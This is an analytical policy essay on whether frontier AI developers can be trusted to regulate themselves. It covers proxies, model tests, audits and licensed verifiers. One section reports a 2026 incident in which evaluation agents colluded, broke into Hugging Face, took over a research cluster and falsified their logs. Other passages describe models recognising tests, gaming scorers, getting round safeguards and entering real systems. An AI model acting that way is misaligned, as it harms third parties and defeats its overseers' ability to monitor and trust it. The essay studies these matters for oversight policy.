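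The lack of a track record weakens the case for trusting developers more than the case for inspection, because trusting developers depends on their knowing how to prevent a catastrophe. A record of success would be the obvious way to show that they know how, but no developer can have one yet. Developers have to offer reasons instead, and a government can't assess them without examining the developers' work. The case for inspection also needs some reason to think that inspection reduces the risk, and for now that reason has to come from other industries and from general arguments about incentives.

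Opponents of regulation can reply that a government shouldn't impose costs that are certain for a benefit that nobody can demonstrate. This is a good objection to very expensive rules. But as a general principle, it would also count against the precautions that developers take voluntarily, which most opponents of regulation want them to keep.

Strigini's point about doubt suggests that the rules most worth having are those that reduce the risk from careless developers. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a developer's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the developer is careless. A rule that halved a careless developer's risk would therefore cut the average nearly in half, even if it did nothing to reduce a careful developer's. Checks for gross carelessness,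 such as missing security or skipped tests, could do this even if the regulator did not know how to improve a careful developer's work.

The regulator has to apply the same reasoning to its own rule. The rule might backfire, for example by taking safety researchers away from their experiments to fill in forms. If there were a 10% chance of this and a 90% chance that the rule would halve the risk, the rule would reduce the expected risk unless backfiring made the risk more than 5.5 times as high. Uncertainty about the rule's effects therefore doesn't make action and inaction equally good bets, but which is better depends on estimates that nobody can check against the accident-free record.

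Regulators can also refuse to count on reliability that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. For AI, a government could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so that a model's failure to refuse a terrorist would not be enough to cause a pandemic. It could also look for evidence short of a catastrophe, such as near misses.

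Someone still has to decide how much unproven risk to accept. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that when engineers can't show that a system meets a strict requirement, one option is to accept a looser one at first and openly treat that choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. A government might reasonably accept some risk from frontier AI in exchange for better medicines or faster economic growth. A developer's expertise makes its evidence valuable to that decision, but doesn't give it any special authority to decide for the people who would be harmed.

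## Whether near misses and model tests can stand in for catastrophes

A government that can't count catastrophes may still be able to track a proxy measure, something measurable that rises and falls with the risk of one. The proxy could be a test result or the number of precursor events, which are near misses or smaller failures that could have been steps toward a catastrophe. If good proxies exist for AI catastrophes, they change the argument over self-regulation in two ways. Customers, investors and governments could reward developers that do well on them, which would give self-regulation a better chance of working. A government could also set limits on the proxy itself and worry less about how developers manage their risks.

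### What a proxy has to do

The Transportation Research Board gives mercury from power plants as an example of a well-chosen target. Mercury can cause neurological illness, but nobody can trace a person's illness to a particular plant. American regulators instead limit how much mercury a plant emits for each unit of energy it produces. Scientists understand how mercury harms people, instruments can measure it at the plant, and the readings are available long before anyone falls ill. A proxy for AI catastrophes would likewise have to rise and fall with the risk, be hard to manipulate, and be available in time for someone to act.

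Near misses could make learning much faster. In an earlier example, it took about 600 years without a catastrophe to show that a law had halved a yearly risk of 1 in 100. Suppose the industry also has ten near misses a year, and the law halves those too. Two years would then typically bring 10 near misses instead of 20. A count of 10 is about 20 times as likely if the rate has halved as if it hasn't changed, so the government would have about as much evidence after two years as it would after 600 years without a catastrophe.

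But the risk of a catastrophe also depends on how likely a near miss is to turn into one, which a count of near misses doesn't measure. With ten near misses a year, the yearly risk is about 10% if one in 100 would escalate, and about 0.01% if one in 100,000 would. A law could also halve the count without reducing the risk, if the only near misses it prevented were those that could not have escalated.

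### Norway's index and the Texas City refinery

Norway's offshore regulator weights different kinds of events in its index of major-accident risk, which fell by about half in a decade. The result depends heavily on the weights. In an invented example, a gas leak counts for 1 point and a loss of control over a well counts for 10. A year with 20 leaks and 2 well incidents then scores 40, and so does a year with 10 leaks and 3 well incidents. But if a well incident is really 20 times as dangerous as a leak, the risk rose by a sixth from the first year to the second, and if it is only five times as dangerous, the risk fell by a sixth.

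Petroleum engineers can estimate these weights sensibly because they know how gas ignites and how wells blow out, but too few disasters have happened to check the estimates.

BP's refinery in Texas City shows the danger of relying on the wrong proxy. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report, the refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history and about a third of the industry average. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker, which reviewed BP's American refineries, concluded that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it had explosions and major leaks under control.

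Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and other common accidents. A refinery can reduce those with handrails and gloves while its alarms and gauges deteriorate. BP's managers watched injury rates, which were easy to collect, but the company had a better proxy in earlier vapor releases. The Chemical Safety Board found at least eight previous releases of flammable vapor from the same vent stack in about ten years.

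The Transportation Research Board warns regulators against focusing on what is easy to measure, which it compares to a drunk's looking for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. It also warns that firms manipulate measures. For example, some small firms moved hazardous chemicals off-site to get below the threshold for regulation and stored some of them in unsafe conditions, which increased the risk.

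The Board recommends that regulators and industry work together to collect and analyze data on near misses, which can help regulators see whether their rules are having an effect and help firms assess themselves. But it thinks the link between such precursors and major accidents may be too weak to support enforceable limits. That judgment is about pipelines and oil platforms, which engineers have studied for decades, so regulators should expect less from AI precursors, at least for now.

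### What AI tests measure

AI developers already rely on proxies, since their safety frameworks tie precautions to test results. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do something harmful. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), for instance, consists of hard questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

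Such a score doesn't show that o3 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a more direct test, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. About 5% of those who could use AI models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and models have improved a great deal since, so this doesn't show that current models are safe. But it does show that a model can beat experts on a written test and still give a beginner little help with laboratory work.

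Tests can also understate a danger. Red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and imagination, so they may miss the best way to use a model. Other people may later connect the model to tools that the testers didn't have. Kasirzadeh adds that people may use a model in conditions quite unlike those of the test, and that it isn't well understood how far red-teaming results apply to those conditions.

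Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a model help with something its developer has forbidden. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This progress probably stops many amateurs, but its effect on the risk of a catastrophe is harder to judge, because one skilled person can spend the seven hours and share the method with everyone else.

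Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to convert test results into estimates of risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, they gave experts the results of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked them for probabilities. The researchers considered the method promising but early, and stressed that capabilities indicate risk without measuring it.

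Estimating risk from a capability test score requires several other uncertain numbers. To estimate the yearly harm from AI-assisted attacks, an analyst might multiply the number of people who would try one, the share who would get hold of a suitable model, the chance that the model would make the difference between failure and success, and the damage from a successful attack. A capability test helps mainly with the third number. If each of the four could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. Writing the estimate down is still useful because other people can see which number they disagree with, but it would be too uncertain to justify fining a developer for exceeding a risk limit.

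Kasirzadeh distinguishes a measure's validity (how well it reflects what it is supposed to measure) from its reliability (how consistent its results are). Texas City's injury rate could have been perfectly reliable without being a valid measure of explosion risk. AI tests often have problems with both. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model tests and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to check whether a difference between models might be due to chance.

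### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes AI unusually hard to measure. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one example of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Those were the models of early 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the problem had grown.

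A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They found evidence that part of the improvement came from the model recognizing the tests, so the rate in real use may have fallen by less.

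For this reason, a regulator learns more from a bad test result than from a good one. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in only 30% of test programs, because it usually recognizes them, while a safe model appears to misbehave in 1%. A regulator who starts out thinking the model equally likely to be dangerous or safe should be 97% sure it is dangerous if it misbehaves, and should still see a 41% chance of danger if it passes. So the government has a strong reason to intervene when a developer's model fails a test, but only a weak reason to stay away when it passes.

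### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a test of hacking ability led to a real break-in. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an AI agent (a model that can carry out long tasks by itself) has to break into practice software and retrieve hidden data. The models ran without many of the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, because the company wanted to learn what they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

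In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry organized by the AI evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. Within a week, the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given exercises that were accidentally impossible to solve. They had found a shortcut to the answers but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

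The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to defeat. But the agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and in the following days they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research computing clusters. A regulator who saw only the ExploitGym scores would have learned none of this.

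Earlier tests had shown that models cheat. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, most of the publicly known cases from six months before involved a single agent altering a test or looking up an answer. The July agents divided up work across hundreds of separate exercises, and some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the group. They also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In other industries, a regulator has to worry that a firm will tamper with its measurements, but here the models tampered with them without the firm's knowledge.

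People disagree about what the incident was a precursor to. Cotra writes that, compared with the earlier cases, it feels more than halfway to AI systems taking over, beginning with the company that built them. A skeptic could answer that the agents were trying to pass a test, that some of them refused to take part, and that better isolation would have stopped them. OpenAI later tested how readily its models attack infrastructure during these exercises, and found that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about the unreleased models that developers use inside their own companies, often with fewer safeguards. The two sides disagree largely about how likely such an incident is to escalate, and one incident can't settle that.

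The incident was also a poor source of timely warning, because OpenAI, the developer, was in the best position to see the early signs but missed their importance. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security staff fixed some weaknesses and let the tests resume, but the leaders handling the problem didn't realize what the messages meant. OpenAI had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

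Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company linked its agents to the attack the next day and told the public on July 21. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security or less interest in publicity, the public might have heard much later or not at all. Most of what outsiders now know comes from the two reports published on August 26, and OpenAI chose to allow the independent one. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigators could examine, and its response to the early signs was outside their remit, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, pointed out.

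### Whether AI now has an accident record

AI now has a record of accidents, though still none of catastrophes. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. A company representative described them at a California legislative hearing in August, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). In each case, someone had mistakenly connected the test to the internet, and the models continued as if the targets were part of the exercise. Meta has also disclosed an incident, and Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

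These cases prove that such things happen, which many people doubted in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes once-hypothetical risks as serious and documented. But the cases are a poor basis for estimating how often such things happen. Three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, but most of those tests presumably had no internet connection, so the models could not have misbehaved this way. The useful figure would be the share of models that broke in when they could have, which Anthropic's representative didn't give.

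Public databases have a similar problem. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, drawing on the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The database relies largely on news coverage, and its entries include deepfakes and harmful chatbot conversations as well as failures of dangerous systems. The count can rise because AI is getting more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention. The database also misses what happens inside developers' own computers, where the most worrying incidents of 2026 began.

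The new state laws on incident reporting could fill that gap, but so far they have added little to the public record. At the August hearing, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face incident didn't meet the threshold for a mandatory report. When a legislator asked whether the office had received any reports, he talked about its work with OpenAI and Anthropic and gave no number. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that often nobody can know whether the risk is higher until someone has investigated, and the report was supposed to supply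 that information.

So California's threshold leaves out many of the near misses that would make the best proxies. The public won't see the individual reports, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The summary could show a trend across the industry, but it won't help customers or investors tell which developers are careful.

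Publishing each developer's total might not help them either. Suppose one developer has 20 near misses in a year and searches so thoroughly that it finds 18. Another has 60, hardly looks, and finds 6. The second developer would look safer despite having three times as many near misses. Anthropic would have had nothing to disclose in August if it hadn't gone through its logs. To interpret what a developer found, a regulator has to know how hard the developer looked, and it can learn this only by examining the developer's work, so proxies don't replace inspection.

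### Rewarding the measurable

Even an accurate proxy can cause trouble once a government attaches rewards or penalties to it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If employees have several duties and their employer can measure only one and pays more for it, they will spend more time on that duty and less on the others. A school that pays teachers by their students' test scores may raise scores but leave students less curious. Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer can sometimes do better with a fixed wage, even when it has a good measure of one duty.

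A developer's safety staff also have duties of both kinds. Suppose ten researchers can either run a set of required tests, which a regulator can count, or search for dangers that nobody has thought of, which it can't. On each job, the first researcher does $1 million worth of good, the second $900,000, and so on down to $100,000 for the tenth. Suppose the developer values this good as much as the public does. With no reward, it would put five researchers on each job. The table shows what happens if the government pays the developer for each researcher who runs the tests.

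| Reward for each researcher on required tests | Researchers on required tests | Researchers searching for new dangers | Value of their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | $8 million |
| $400,000 | 7 | 3 | $7.6 million |
| $1 million | 10 | 0 | $5.5 million |

With the largest reward, the developer does twice as much testing, but nobody searches for new dangers and the staff's work is worth about a third less. A regulator who looked only at the tests would mistake this for an improvement. A penalty for too little testing would have the same effect as the reward.

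The example assumes that the developer can't hire anyone else and would have divided its staff well if left alone. A developer that cared only about profit might have assigned nobody to either job, and the reward would then help by at least getting the tests done. Rewarding test results therefore does the most good with careless developers and can do harm with careful ones. This is a problem for a government that doesn't know which kind it is dealing with.

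BP's managers had harmful incentives. The Chemical Safety Board found that their performance contracts gave the most weight to financial results and cost. The contracts also counted deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents but included no measure of the refinery's explosion risk, so a manager with a limited budget had good reason to spend it on preventing falls rather than explosions.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable duties to different people, so that a strong incentive for one doesn't draw effort from the other. AI developers could run the required tests while a public body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, paid its own researchers a fixed salary to look for unfamiliar dangers. The Transportation Research Board recommends tracking a range of measures beyond those in the rules, since a firm that improves only on the official measure has probably learned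 to game it.

A government can also use proxies to decide where to send inspectors, without using them to grade developers. A failed test or a run of near misses would prompt an inspection, and a good score wouldn't exempt a developer from one. This would weaken the incentive to chase scores, though a developer that dreaded inspections would still have a reason not to look for problems. The approach works only if warnings reach the inspectors. The signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May would have justified an inspection, but no inspector knew about them.

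## Whether outsiders can see how well a developer manages risk

Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe directly, so the dispute over self-regulation depends heavily on how much outsiders can see of a developer's risk management.

### Existence, adherence and effectiveness

An outsider can ask whether a developer has a safety plan, whether it follows the plan, and whether following the plan lowers the risk. These questions need very different evidence.

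Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that fails until it has better safeguards. Anyone can read the framework and see these requirements. But an outsider needs the test results, the dates of the tests and the release, and a chance to question the staff who made the decision to check whether the developer complied. The outsider also needs some assurance that the developer's records are complete and unaltered.

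To confirm that a developer's safeguards work, an outsider would have to know how many attacks would have happened without them, which can't be observed.

A few precautions are easier to judge. A company can hire hackers to try to steal its model weights, and if they succeed within a week, its security is inadequate. But a model that nobody can steal may still help a terrorist who pays to use it. To judge the whole plan, an outsider has to rely on an argument that its precautions would work together, and nobody has much experience of which such arguments turn out to be sound.

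A developer's adherence to its safety plan is easier to score than the plan's effectiveness, so people may mistake one for the other. Suppose one developer follows every step of a plan that reduces its risk by 10%. Another carries out half of a plan that would reduce its risk by 60%, and gets half the benefit, a 30% reduction. An auditor who checked only adherence would rate the first developer higher, even though the second reduced its risk more.

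### What food inspectors could see

Coglianese and Lazer found troubling evidence from the first years of the American rules that make food plants plan against contamination.

The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year. Inspectors read the firm's plan and records and examined one product line, usually one of the riskiest. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they could only check the paperwork. If a plant had five lines and inspectors chose among them at random, they would see any given line in operation about once every ten years. They also had to rely on the firm's records for anything else they didn't see, including how the staff handled the emergencies described in the plan, unless one happened during the visit.

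Three years after the program began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the agency's rules.

The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, so it could observe adherence much better. But these inspectors generally didn't know enough about microbes to evaluate a plan's design. Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Coglianese and Lazer point out that firms might then be stuck with their old plans, or use new ones for years before anyone reviewed them. It is also hard to tell whether two violations are the same when every plant writes its own rules, and inspectors recorded repeat violations inconsistently, partly because the department had no uniform criteria for identifying them.

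An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems because it would oversee so few companies, but it would have to review plans much faster than the food inspectors did to keep up with new models.

More inspectors would do less to prevent concealment. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the hazards a firm is best placed to find may also be the ones it can best conceal. A meat company might learn from experience that a certain machine occasionally contaminates the product in a way no visitor would notice. The law lets the company write its own plan so that it will use such knowledge. But the company gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially if fixing it is expensive. It can also falsify its records, and has little reason not to unless an employee is willing and able to report it.

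An AI developer could discover that an unreleased model starts to deceive its supervisors once it has worked continuously for several days. If the developer's risk management framework doesn't mention this behavior, an inspector who checks whether the developer follows the framework has no reason to look for it. The developer could then pass the inspection without addressing the danger.

The Department of Agriculture could check whether the plans were working by testing samples of meat against its limits for E. coli and Salmonella. The tests covered few samples, and plants sometimes had to ship meat before the results arrived, but they provided some evidence independent of the firms. An AI regulator would have to rely on model tests and near misses, which predict catastrophes much less reliably than bacteria predict food poisoning.

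### What developers let the public see

Outsiders can most easily check whether a frontier AI developer has a risk management framework, since developers publish them. Developers have been less reliable about publishing reports on individual models. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a short report on the model and its safety, until about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

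Several groups have tried to score developers. In July 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI rated how well companies manage risk, and the Future of Life Institute graded their safety practices more broadly in its AI Safety Index.

| Developer | SaferAI rating | AI Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C− |
| xAI | 18% | D |

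Both groups put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but neither thought any company was doing well. They disagreed about whether Meta was better than Google DeepMind. The scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a company can raise its score by writing a better document without changing what its staff do.

In a third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at adherence by searching for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

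The 11 companies that scored those zeros probably do protect their most valuable property, but they have good reason not to describe their security in public. A public score therefore can't distinguish excellent secret security from none at all, and only someone with access inside the company can tell which it has.

Some of the best evidence of broken commitments comes from the companies themselves. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model out of some tests. These lapses were small, but outsiders would have had no way of finding them.

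Revisions to a safety policy are easier to see than lapses in following it, but they can be just as hard to interpret. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting model weights so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic included the change in its list of policy revisions, so anyone could see that the company now promised less. Outsiders couldn't tell whether its security staff had concluded that the old standard was unreasonable or the company would have failed to meet it.

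A framework can also be too ambiguous for outsiders to tell whether a developer is following it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not implemented the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework requires at that level. OpenAI replied that the requirement was meant for models that can also work independently for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute was mostly about what OpenAI had promised, so better access to its records might not have settled it.

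Outside reviewers can see more if a developer lets them in. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they had worked. METR tried to come closer to judging effectiveness in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users or developer. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with parts of the reasoning. The review was a real test of Anthropic's argument by experts, but METR relied largely on information that Anthropic gave it, and a risk that low would be nearly impossible to check against experience.

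Employees can reveal what a company hides from its reviewers. The AI Safety Index reported in July 2025 that, of the seven companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so after news reports about its restrictive exit agreements. The law has started to give employees more protection. For instance, Connecticut's SB 5 includes protections for frontier AI whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Employees are most useful as witnesses to whether a company follows its rules, because someone who saw a manager cancel a required test can report it. An employee who thinks the test was useless may be right, but colleagues with the same information may disagree.

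### Private verifiers with a government license

Some scholars and politicians want to solve the problem of access by licensing private organizations to examine developers. Under the "regulatory markets" proposed by Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which governments would license and hold to safety standards. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces several bills to this idea and to related work by Dean Ball and the nonprofit Fathom. Under the model in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set outcome-based standards, and competing verifiers would check whether AI systems meet them. Supporters argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, and that competition would make them improve their methods as the technology changes.

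This arrangement makes good sense for something like self-driving cars. A state could set a maximum number of injuries per million miles and revoke the license of any verifier whose approved cars exceeded it. Verifiers would then compete to find cheaper ways of making cars safe.

A state could also cap the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at, for example, 1 in 100,000, but it couldn't find out whether a developer had met that limit, so every verifier could claim that its clients had. Developers would have little reason to choose the verifier with the best methods over the one that charged least or asked the fewest questions, so competition might make verification worse.

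The most detailed American proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create separate duties covering whether a developer's framework exists, is followed and is effective. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year to report whether it had substantially complied and describe any material departures. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and the company's practices were adequate, and to report at least every six months.

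These verifiers would see far more than the public does now. They could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models that a company uses only internally. They would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it, and the report would have to describe any significant limits on their access. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

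The bill is much weaker on effectiveness. It requires verifiers to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%. One honest verifier might put that chance at 0.1% and approve the model, while another might put it at 10% and reject it. By the rule of three, about 60 similar models would have to cause no catastrophe before verifiers could rule out a chance above 5%.

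The target would also be lenient even if everyone could measure the risk. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance would save $5 billion in expected losses, but the developer wouldn't need it to pass.

The Commerce Department would have the same difficulty supervising the verifiers. Before licensing one, it would have to find every part of the applicant's plan adequate to keep risk at an acceptable level. That is close to the judgment that supporters of private verification think governments are poorly equipped to make. The department would also have to revoke the license if models the verifier had approved turned out not to meet the target, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's warning about the problem. But neither a catastrophe nor a decade without one would prove how well the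 verifier had judged the odds. Because the department couldn't measure verifiers' results, it would probably regulate their process instead, using the bill's other grounds for revocation, such as a misleading plan, a failure to follow the plan or a loss of independence.

Supporters can fairly answer that judging the methods of a few verifiers is easier than judging every model, and the bill provides for expert panels to help. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom compares verification to an independent crash test rather than an audit of whether a lab kept its word. But engineers know what happens to people in car crashes, and a car can't change its behavior because it is being tested, as an AI model might. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors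 could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. It adds that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

The FRONTIER Act is a bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026, and it had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea of independent audits that month, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind. A careful developer might welcome a way to prove that it is careful. Developers would also gain from the bill's clause stopping states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and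 incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California and New York laws among the clause's targets. If federal verification worked badly, states would have little power to compensate.

California and Connecticut have both passed laws on private verifiers. California's governor approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), although LawAI describes the bill as having failed. The bill had changed considerably by then. One version would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private body. By January 2026, the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

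Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). A bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot program in which up to five verifiers would check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. LawAI explains that certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Compliance with a privacy law is much easier to check than whether the chance of catastrophe is low. The state could therefore learn something from the pilot about how honest and competent private verifiers are, but little about whether they can judge catastrophic risk.

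### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Under most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. LawAI objects that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. It would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment. This conflict of interest could be severe in frontier AI because verifiers would have few potential clients. If there were six developers and a verifier worked for two of them, losing either could cost the verifier half its income.

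Coglianese and Lazer raised the same concern about private certifiers in other industries. A government that relies on certifiers has to find out whether a firm broke the rules and whether the certifier should have noticed. They also saw advantages in using certifiers, since a specialist that works for many similar firms can learn the job better and government inspectors can concentrate on firms that avoid being audited.

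Defenders can reply that a verifier has a strong reason to be honest if dishonesty could lose it its license. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they would lose their licenses if they stopped being independent. It would also forbid developers to tie an annual compliance auditor's pay to the results. These rules would stop crude bribery, but a verifier could still be lenient with a client to keep the contract. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they were guilty of willful misconduct, so victims would have little recourse against a verifier that was merely careless.

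An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how serious this conflict can be and how to reduce it. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

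A government could likewise assign verifiers to AI developers and pay them from a fund that all the developers contributed to. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* instead proposes a single organization, modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would fund it and sit on its board alongside independent directors, and a federal agency would supervise it. No developer could choose a lenient verifier, but developers might still jointly press for lenient rules. The paper acknowledges this danger but argues that companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see.

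Gujarat's practice of repeating the checks would be harder to copy for AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment to confirm a verifier's findings. This should work well for adherence, because a second team can find out whether a developer ran a required test before releasing a model. But a second verifier could only give another opinion about the chance of a catastrophe, whereas the second team in Gujarat could measure the pollution itself. If both verifiers had learned their methods from the same people, the second might well make the same mistake as the first.

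## Whether developers would bear enough of the loss

A developer that expected to pay for any catastrophe it caused would have a reason to be careful even if nobody could see how careful it was. A court doesn't need to measure the risk in advance, because it can order the company to pay after the harm has happened. Liability could therefore make self-regulation work, provided that developers stand to lose enough.

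### Liability compared with regulation

Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether a society should make firms pay for accidents or regulate them in advance (*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*). Liability has the advantage if firms know more about a risk than the government does, because each firm can choose the precautions that are worth their cost. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, since courts act only after an accident, while a regulator must oversee careful and careless firms all the time. Regulation has the advantage if a firm couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, or if its victims might never sue.

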